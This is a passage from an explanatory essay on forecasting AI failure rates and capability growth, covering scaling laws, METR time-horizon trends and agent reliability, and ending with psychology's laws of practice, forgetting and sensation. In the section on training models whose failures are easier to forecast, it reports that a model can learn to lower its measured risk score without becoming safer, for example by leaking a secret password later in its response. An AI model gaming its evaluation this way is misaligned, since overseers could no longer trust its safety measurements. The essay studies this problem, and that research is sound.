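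Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the meaning stayed the same. The probability measured for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general. They then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and because the split was random, both sets contained rewordings of the same requests. The method also requires access to the model's internals and uses another model to judge which responses are harmful.

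*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours using only the model's responses. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and so on, four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. At each stage, the method searches near the prompts that passed the previous one. It estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another language model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

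### Training a model whose failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, fitted the line to the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the line's error on the deployment set.

In one experiment, users tried to make a language model reveal a password it was instructed to keep secret. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and the error fell by a factor of 14. The worst failures also became less severe in both experiments.

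A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum removed a safeguard that blocked changes raising a query's risk, and they kept the same split throughout training. The forecasts still improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

At first, models trained on the toxic prompts answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to the wrong part of the response. Gentler training with a corrected penalty left 79 of 80 ordinary responses normal and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 3.

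Developers who use this method still have to score deployment-sized sets of queries during training. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when developers need many forecasts from small tests of similar queries. They also recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, because a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its response.

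## Do errors and capabilities follow the laws claimed for training compute and for time?

The forecasts so far are for a model that already exists. Developers also want to know how often a model they haven't trained yet will fail, and they usually extrapolate along either the computing power used in training ("compute") or the calendar date.

### A power law with a floor

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss on text the models hadn't seen. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. On log-log plots the loss fell along straight lines, with an exponent of about 0.076 in the number of parameters, 0.095 in the amount of training data and 0.050 in compute. At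 an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%.

A pure power law heads for zero, but loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models and summarised the results with a formula that has a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade N against D. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

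N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

If developers always split their compute in the best way, then, loss is a single power law in compute plus a constant.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses off the published plots, refitted the formula and got α = 0.35, β = 0.37 and E = 1.82. They found that the original values fitted the data badly. The original error bars were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and the DeepMind team had probably made fewer than 500. Because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the bars were about 35 times too narrow. A member of the DeepMind team traced the bad fit to software that had stopped searching for the best parameters too early.

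The mistake matters for anyone who uses the formula to plan a training run. DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, a choice based mainly on two other methods in the 2022 paper. For the same compute, the original fit puts the optimum at about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, while the 2024 fit puts it at about 73 billion and 1.3 trillion.

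### Why the exponents differed

The 2020 and 2022 teams disagreed about how much of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. The 2020 team found that the best model size N grows with training compute C as N ∝ C^0.73, while the 2022 team found something close to N ∝ C^0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier training schedules, which didn't adjust the learning rate to the length of each run. Later researchers found another cause, which was that the 2020 team left embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, out of its parameter counts. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models than of big ones, so leaving them out understates the size of small models the most, and the best model size then seems to grow faster with compute. This is another example of the offset problem, in which an unrecorded amount of x bends the line.

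The exponents for loss differed even more. With the 2024 values, αβ/(α+β) is 0.18, more than three times the 0.050 of 2020. Most of that gap comes from the floor, E. The local slope of a power law with a floor is b·(1 − E/L), which at a loss of 2.5 is 0.18 × (1 − 1.82/2.5), or 0.05. The close match with the 2020 exponent is partly luck, because the two teams used different text. But an analyst who fitted a pure power law to losses around 2.5 would have found an exponent near 0.05 even if the 2022 formula were exactly right.

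The table extends both laws from a loss of 2.5.

| Compute | Pure power law, exponent 0.050 | Power law with a floor of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 2.02 |

After one tenfold increase the forecasts differ by 2%. After three, the pure power law has gone below the floor.

### Loss is not a failure rate

A model with a loss of 2 gives the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, in the geometric mean. Its failure rate needn't be 86%, because loss averages over all tokens, including commas and names nobody could guess, while a failure usually depends on a few important tokens.

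Even if the error rate on each token that matters falls as a power law, the failure rate on the whole task can follow a very different curve. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. Suppose also that the error rate per token starts at 30% and falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.2. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − error rate)^20.

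| Compute | Error per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% | 54% |

A 100-question test would probably show no correct answers in the first row and one or two in the second, after which the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, who later led the study of pass@k, made this argument with two colleagues in 2023. They looked at abilities that other researchers had described as emerging suddenly on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. With scores that gave partial credit, the same models often improved smoothly.

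The failure rate on the whole 20-token task follows the same power law as the error per token only when that error is far below 1 in 20, where the failure rate is nearly 20 times the error. When the error per token is well above 1 in 20, the failure rate is close to 100% and almost flat. So a developer can't apply an exponent measured on loss to failures, and an exponent measured while most attempts fail won't hold once failures become rare.

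### Loss since 2022

Outsiders can't check whether the leading models' loss still follows the 2022 formula, because developers rarely publish loss and compute for the same model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), but not their compute. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

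*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Loss also fell unevenly before the bend. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and still about 0.90 for the reasoning model o3, two years after GPT-4.

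Some of this may be an artefact of measurement. Ord suspects so, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on token length.

Even a real bend in the trend over time wouldn't refute a power law in compute. Compute could have grown faster after February 2026, or better methods could have lowered A and B while the exponents stayed the same. Without compute figures for the 13 models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

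Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he released Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that better algorithms have driven recent growth in capability more than compute has. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but a developer who needs less compute each year for the same result isn't moving along a fixed curve.

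Loss no longer tracks capability, because it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from scores. This can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

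| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and the second-lowest score. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that a company can shift its loss by changing the training data mix or the test format, and that companies measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes.

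The 2020 and 2022 formulas can therefore still accurately describe pretraining by a fixed method but be of little use for forecasting what the next model can do.

### An exponential in time

METR's forecast doesn't use compute. When METR first plotted AI agents' time horizons against their release dates, in March 2025, the logarithm of the horizon rose along a nearly straight line, with r² = 0.98 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. On METR's newer tasks, the doubling time is about four months. The horizon estimates don't use the release dates, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical", as Nguyen and Fithian put it, and no theory predicts it.

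In METR's curve, the odds of failing a task of length t are (t/h)^β, where h is the time horizon, so if h grows exponentially, the odds of failing any fixed task fall exponentially. If h doubles every four months and β is 0.6, those odds halve every 4/0.6 = 6.7 months. If an agent fails a ten-minute task 7% of the time, its successor about a year and a half later would fail it 1% of the time. This holds only if β stays the same across generations and the failure rate doesn't hit a floor, and METR's data can't establish either condition at short task lengths.

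METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports robustness checks in which the doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves changed by as much as a factor of 2.3. This would be expected if most errors multiply all horizons by a similar amount, which moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. Forecasts of when agents will reach a given horizon are therefore fairly robust to these errors, much more so than estimates of what today's agents can do.

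Errors that grow with task length would change the slope of the trend, and they are more likely now that the longest tasks rely on guesses of how long humans take. For example, when METR corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models fell by less, which flattened the line slightly. But when METR re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged task suite in January 2026, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals.

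The November update also added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues for work that a program can check, but models are weaker where success takes judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The trend describes tasks to which developers can easily apply reinforcement learning, and it isn't clear that it extends to others.

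The rate of improvement hasn't been constant even on checkable tasks. The research group Epoch AI finds that METR's trend sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that its own capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It found the clearest speed-ups in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. An exponential trend is less reliable for forecasting once its rate has changed, because the analyst also has to forecast the next change.

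Whether progress is "exponential" also depends on the units. The index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared, while the horizon grew exponentially over roughly the same period. Nguyen and Fithian got a similar result from METR's own data. They estimated each AI's ability on an abstract scale instead of in hours, and after rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The same test results therefore show ability rising linearly on the abstract scale and exponentially in human hours, much as the earthquake law is an exponential in magnitude and a power law in energy.

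### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February 2026, fitted METR's horizons with a sigmoid instead. This is an S-shaped curve,

h = γ/(1 + e^(−δ(d − d₀))),

where d is the date, γ is the ceiling and d₀ is the inflection point, at which the curve is steepest and has reached half its ceiling. Long before d₀ the sigmoid is almost exactly exponential. It falls short of that exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so the gap is 1% when the horizon is at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection. METR's confidence intervals are too wide to reveal the smaller of these gaps, so a plateau would be nearly invisible until agents were about halfway to it.

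Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025. Their sigmoid put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed, and its mean squared error was 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These errors imply that the sigmoid's BIC is about 35 points better, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. By the usual conventions, that is very strong evidence for the sigmoid.

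The comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues concede. They scored both curves by squared error in minutes, but only the sigmoid had been fitted to minimise that error. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The score depends almost entirely on the last few models, since a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds barely changes it. The fitting method also affected the score of another model they tried, in which base capability and reasoning each grow exponentially. This model reduces to METR's plain exponential when the contribution of reasoning is zero, so it should never fit worse. Yet its error was higher, at 2,875, because they had fitted it to the results on individual tasks rather than by minimising squared error in minutes.

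They also concede that they scored every curve on the same data they fitted it to, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to the exponential and ask others to check both against later data.

Those data are now available. Around June 2025 the best agents had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so a sigmoid with its inflection there has a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the newest model in their sample, had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

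Ge and colleagues' main forecast lasted a little longer. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. In their fit, the product stays close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They also derived that when several technologies with sigmoid growth arrive at regular intervals, overall capability first grows exponentially, then at a rate that declines as each technology matures, and finally levels off.

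That forecast was too low even before the predicted flattening began. Starting from about 2.7 hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.5 hours in February 2026, which is also below the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's November update found no plateau on checkable tasks, more than four months after the two curves were supposed to diverge. In their theory, new breakthroughs would keep growth going, so a breakthrough could explain the miss, but a forecast that allows for unspecified breakthroughs is hard to score.

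The failure of this plateau to appear doesn't show that growth will continue. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would fit everything METR has measured about as well as an exponential does. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four curves for the growth of ability over time. Their scores for predicting left-out data differ by at most about six points, and they give similar values for the past but very different forecasts.

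Extrapolating the old exponential did badly too. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon of any model by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24. In early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that it contains both 6.4 hours, which a seven-month doubling time would predict from Opus 4.5, and 7.7 hours, which a four-month doubling time would predict. A single result like this can rule out a low ceiling, but it can't show how fast the horizon is growing.

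### Reliability has lagged

An agent that completes longer tasks isn't necessarily dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. They used the 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were.

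They combined these measurements into scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, then averaged the three scores. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

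Consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. It is 1 when all runs have the same result and falls towards 0 as p approaches one half. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. As models improve, tasks move from never solved to sometimes solved, which lowers the score. Some of the lag may come from this formula, and consistency should recover as models come to solve those tasks every time.

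The user's problem is still real. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* website describes a large gap between pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.8, at least one of five succeeds 99.97% of the time, and all five succeed 33% of the time. The first figure applies to someone who can check the answers and pick a good one, while a company that lets an agent handle refunds unattended gets something closer to the second.

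This result seems to conflict with METR's repeated runs, most of which agree with each other. They probably agree because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so most are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent, and only those in between can produce mixed results.

Rabanser and colleagues don't fit a curve to reliability over time, and they couldn't say much about its shape from two benchmarks with one software setup each. Their finding still limits what anyone can infer from METR's exponential. The length of the tasks that agents complete half the time has grown quickly, but their consistency on a given task hasn't improved quickly over roughly the same two years.

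### One history, two laws

When compute grows exponentially, the derivation in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* turns a power law in compute into an exponential in time. It also works in reverse, so one history can support both laws. Suppose error falls exponentially with time T, and compute grows exponentially:

E = E₀·e^(−rT) and C = C₀·e^(gT).

Solving the second equation for time gives T = ln(C/C₀)/g, and substituting this into the first gives

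E = E₀·(C/C₀)^(−r/g).

If error falls exponentially over time at rate r while compute grows exponentially at rate g, error falls as a power law in compute with exponent r/g. If error halves every year while compute quadruples, the exponent is ln 2/ln 4, or 0.5. A log-log plot of error against compute would then be a straight line even if compute had no effect and error fell for some other reason, so the line alone doesn't show that compute drives progress.

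The two laws give different forecasts once compute grows at a different rate. If compute starts to double each year instead of quadrupling, the error after five years is 3% of its starting value under the exponential in time and 18% under the power law in compute. Both laws fit the past data equally well, so we can't choose between them for planning by fitting the data better.

In principle, a regression that includes both the date and the logarithm of compute can separate their effects, but the two rise together. If their correlation across models is 0.95, the standard errors of both effects are about three times as large as they would be with unrelated variables, and at 0.99 they are about seven times as large. Models that depart from the trend help, such as an old model with unusually high compute or a new one with unusually little. New models with unusually little compute are now common.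 Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models, which improved while their training compute stayed modest, count against any fixed power law in compute, since a fixed curve gives the same error for the same compute in any year. They don't show that time is the right variable either, because time only stands in for research, data and experiments, whose pace can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a recent METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

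### Forecasting 62 technologies from their own past

Economists ran into the same problem decades earlier with the cost of manufactured goods. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of a product falls as a power law in the number of units ever made. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws are equivalent if production grows exponentially. The derivation is the same as the one above, with cumulative production in place of compute.

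Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these laws in 2013 on cost and production records for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which is held-out extrapolation applied to history. For each technology, they fitted six laws, including versions based on yearly production or on production and time together, to the data up to a past year. They then forecast the cost in each later year on record, and repeated this for every possible starting year. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. Errors for the same technology tend to be similar, so they ranked the laws with a statistical model that allows for this instead of simply averaging.

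Wright's power law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's exponential close behind. The two laws performed almost identically because, as in Sahal's explanation, production of most of the technologies had itself grown roughly exponentially. Errors grew in a regular way as forecasts looked further ahead, so Nagy and colleagues could estimate how wrong a forecast for a typical technology was likely to be.

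The sample probably favours technologies that succeeded, because nobody keeps long cost records for the ones that failed. Still, testing a law on 62 histories from many starting years gives a far better idea of its reliability than a good fit to one series. AI forecasters have only one short series for each measure, and extrapolating from past data hasn't worked well. Extrapolating METR's seven-month doubling time for two years from the start of 2024 would have predicted that horizons would grow about 11-fold. If they doubled every four months instead, they would have grown 64-fold, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of six, even though the trend line had an r² of 0.98.

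## Which of psychology's named laws survived testing?

Psychologists have been testing their curves since the 1830s, whereas AI forecasters have only a few years of data. Psychologists have named laws of perception, movement, choice, learning and forgetting, and later researchers have refitted most of them with better data. The law of practice is the most similar to the AI claims, because it too describes a performance measure that falls with experience, and psychologists first found it in averaged data.

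### The power law of practice

People get faster at a task as they repeat it, but the gains shrink with practice. In 1926 Snoddy reported this pattern for people learning to trace a figure they could see only in a mirror. In 1959 Crossman plotted cigar-machine operators' speed against the number of cigars they had made, up to about ten million.

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the pattern famous as a law in 1981. They collected 15 data sets, from motor skills and simple perceptual decisions to problem solving, and averaged each one over its participants. According to Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, a power function then fitted better than an exponential in all 15. The two curves were

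T = A + B·N^(−r) and T = A + B·e^(−rN),

where T is the average time a response takes, N is the number of trials and A is a floor.

Under the exponential, every trial closes the same fraction r of the remaining gap to the floor. Under the power law, the fraction on trial N is r/N, so with r = 0.5 the tenth trial closes about 5% of the remaining gap and the hundredth about 0.5%. Several theories of skill assumed this slowdown was real and tried to explain it. Gordon Logan's instance theory, for example, derived it from a race between memories of earlier trials.

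Averaging exponentials with different rates can produce the same slowdown as a power law. So in 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted both curves to each person separately, and sometimes to each person's responses to a single item. Their survey covered 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and they proposed repealing the power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that the exponential gave the better description in more than 80% of individual cases.

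The exponential might have fitted better in their comparison only because it was more flexible. Evans and colleagues cite work on forgetting in which exponentials were more flexible than power functions when both had a floor, and less flexible when neither did. Some people also improve slowly at the start, which worsens the fit of a power function more than that of an exponential because the power function is steeper there.

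### An exponential that starts late

To deal with both problems, Evans and colleagues added a delay τ to each curve. The exponential became

T = A + B·(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN)),

which is the ordinary exponential when τ = 0. With r = 0.05, an ordinary exponential closes half the gap to the floor in 14 trials. With τ = 20, the first half takes 62 trials, but near the end the remaining gap again halves every 14 trials, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

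They refitted 17 data sets from the 2000 survey with a hierarchical model. They compared the curves using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict a data point left out of the fit. The delayed exponential came first in 11 data sets, the ordinary exponential in 4, the delayed power function in 2 and the ordinary power function in none.

Both exceptions were in mental arithmetic, and one was close to a tie. Evans and colleagues suggest that mental arithmetic may involve several learning processes with different speeds.

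The power function also gave estimates that can't be right. For one person learning a complex sequence of key presses, its estimates of the typical time were 15.9 seconds on the first trial and 0.11 seconds after unlimited practice. The exponential's estimates were 6.3 and 1.71 seconds. A forecaster who trusted the power function would have expected years of further improvement that was physically impossible.

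Three of the four researchers had also written the 2000 survey, and most of the data were the same, so this is a better analysis of old evidence rather than an independent test. They added one new data set, from people checking sums such as "F + 9 = O", where the number means steps through the alphabet. In 71% of the series, people sped up suddenly, presumably when they began to remember answers instead of counting. The delayed exponential scored best of the four curves, but it fitted badly in around half of the series because people sometimes went back to counting after they had started to remember.

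### Why some researchers still use power functions

One defence comes from a theory that ties practice to forgetting. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, proposed that each practice of an item leaves a trace whose strength decays as t^(−d), where t is the time since that practice. The item's total strength is the sum over all practices, and the time to respond is a floor plus a constant divided by that sum. If the practices are evenly spaced, the sum after n of them is

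1^(−d) + 2^(−d) + … + n^(−d) ≈ n^(1−d)/(1−d),

so response time falls towards its floor as a power law with exponent 1 − d. A power law of forgetting therefore produces a power law of practice. In one experiment the fitted d was 0.61, which predicts an exponent of 0.39 for practice, and a power function fitted directly to the practice data gave 0.41.

Anderson and colleagues had participants memorise when events took place, then learn to apply the hidden rules behind the times. Some practised up to 240 times, and some had gaps as long as 400 days. The theory fitted the average response times well, but only after the researchers let "psychological time" slow down once a session ended. In their combined fit, a day away from the task caused only as much forgetting as 10 to 15 minutes inside it. When they kept a single clock running at normal speed, the misfit rose from 1,243 to 2,103, where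 noise alone would produce about 800. The power law therefore held over psychological time, whose speed they had estimated from the same data. They wrote that they wouldn't claim their work was decisive on the shape of forgetting.

A second defence is that people follow a new power law each time they change their method. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 learning curves from the brain-training website Lumosity, each with 500 scores from one person on one game. The average curve for each game followed a single power law with r² above 0.99. Most individual curves needed two or three power laws joined end to end. At 78% of the joins the player's score dropped at first, but within 50 games the new curve had usually overtaken the old one.

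Donner and Hardy's data are much stronger evidence for changes of method than for power laws. After allowing for noise, a single power law explained 86.0% of the variation and joined power laws explained 90.7%. A simpler version of the joined power laws explained 90.57%, only slightly more than the 90.43% explained by joined exponentials with the same number of parameters. Before fitting any curves, Donner and Hardy also replaced each raw score with the bell-curve value for its rank. This stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, so a shape that fits the transformed scores may not fit the originals.

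Other recent studies show the same split between fits to individuals and fits to averages. Cochrane and Green (2021), in *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models*, trained students for about an hour on each of two days to detect odd textures or the direction of moving dots. They fitted each person's trials without averaging. The exponential family had the better BIC in both tasks, with an ordinary exponential for the textures and usually a Weibull for the dots. *Visual Perceptual Learning of Form–Motion Integration*, a 2024 study, found that a power function had the best AIC and BIC, but it fitted average thresholds from eight sessions. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* also fitted power functions to group medians, although the survey had warned against this 25 years earlier.

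No single smooth curve describes practice that goes on for years. Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, followed 39,157 Lumosity players over five years. Players who returned after 100 days started about 20% below where they had started their previous session, and those who returned after 400 days started about 50% below, but they recovered within a few games. The best-fitting model combined a slow exponential for lasting skill with a fast one for warm-up, which fades between sessions. All four models in the study were built from exponentials, so it didn't test a power function.

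Stafford and Vaci, reviewing what digital games reveal about skill, say researchers still disagree about which function best describes improvement with practice. That is fair for long practice outside the laboratory. But when an individual learns a simple laboratory task over hours or days, the evidence points fairly strongly to response time falling exponentially toward a floor, often after a slow start. The power law describes the group's average.

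### Forgetting curves

Hermann Ebbinghaus began the study of forgetting in the 1880s with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. He saved 58% after 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 36% after nine hours, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. An exponential curve that fell from 58% to 44% in 40 minutes would fall to about 2% after nine hours.

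A power law fits much better, since the local slope of Ebbinghaus's data is about 0.13 both before and after the first day. According to Rubin and Wenzel (1996), he proposed a different formula, 100·a/((log t)^b + a), and mentioned no others. With his constants it gives 57% after 20 minutes and 21% after 31 days.

In 2015 Murre and Dros published a replication of Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, in which one person spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays from 20 minutes to 31 days. The results resembled Ebbinghaus's from the 1880s. They also suggested that the curve has a small upward jump at 24 hours, perhaps because of sleep. A power function and a sum of two exponentials fitted the individual curves about equally well.

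Most researchers after Ebbinghaus had compared a few formulas for forgetting on a few data sets. Rubin and Wenzel compared 105 two-parameter formulas on 210 published data sets. They kept only data sets with at least five points that were smooth enough for some formula to fit closely. A logarithm, a power function, an exponential in the square root of time, and a hyperbola in the square root of time fit best. These four fit too similarly to tell which was best, but memory for events in people's own lives followed a different pattern.

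The table shows why the choice matters. All four curves pass through 60% after one day and 30% after 16 days.

| Delay | Logarithm | Power function | Exponential in √t | Hyperbola in √t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 days | 45% | 42% | 48% | 45% |
| 16 days | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 year | below zero | 14% | 0.9% | 9% |

### Do individuals forget along a power curve?

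Most of the published curves were averages over people. Wixted and Ebbesen showed in 1991 that the power function a·t^(−b) described averaged forgetting in several kinds of experiment. Anderson and Tweney (1997), whose simulations were described in the discussion of averaging, objected that each person's forgetting might be exponential even if the average was not.

Wixted and Ebbesen (1997), in *Genuine power curves in forgetting*, answered with the individual fits mentioned earlier, in which the power function still fit much better. But neither curve in the dispute allowed for memories that people keep indefinitely. If such memories exist, leaving them out can make exponential forgetting look like a power law.

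Later researchers tested the same people from one minute to 28 days after they studied a list of words, collecting more observations per person than earlier experiments had. They used hierarchical models and allowed for a floor below which memory would not fall. The exponential function fitted the individual data best, but the power function did better once they penalized each curve for its flexibility. In every analysis, the estimated floor was above the level of guessing.

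Long-term data also suggest that forgetting can stop before everything is lost. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported tests of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school or college up to 50 years earlier. Their knowledge fell for three to six years, then much of it stayed level for around 25 years.

Whether forgetting follows a power law may depend on what the tester measures. In *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, people's memory of body tilt faded exponentially. Its discussion suggests that a basic perception may leave one trace that fades at one rate, while a more complicated memory may leave several that fade at different rates and together look like a power law, even within one person. *A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* used a model of recognition to estimate the strength of each memory from response times. That strength closely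 followed a power function of how many items earlier the person had seen the one being tested. The paper also notes that the form of a forgetting curve depends on the scale used for each variable.

The surviving claim is that forgetting slows down more than a single exponential without a floor allows. The power function summarizes this pattern well, but the case for it as the exact law is no stronger than the case for a few other functions.

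### Weber, Fechner and Stevens on sensation

In the 1830s Ernst Weber found that the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is proportional to its size, or ΔI = k·I. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, they can just tell 1,000 grams from 1,020. For the loudness of noise, the fraction k stays nearly constant while intensity rises more than a millionfold. The fraction is larger for very faint stimuli, where ΔI = k·(I + I₀), with a constant offset I₀, fits better. For pure tones, k shrinks slowly as intensity rises, roughly as I^(−0.07), so it falls by a factor of about 2.7 over a millionfold range. Psychologists call this the "near miss" to Weber's law.

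The evidence for Weber's law comes from individuals, since a typical experiment tests a few people thousands of times each. In 2019, Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues, who trained rats to compare sounds, called the law the most firmly established regularity in sensation. They attributed it to how the brain accumulates noisy evidence before a decision.

Gustav Fechner built a second law on Weber's in 1860. He assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. After n steps the stimulus is I₀·(1 + k)^n, so

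n = ln(I/I₀)/ln(1 + k),

and sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity. With k = 2%, each doubling of a weight takes 35 steps, however heavy the weight is to begin with.

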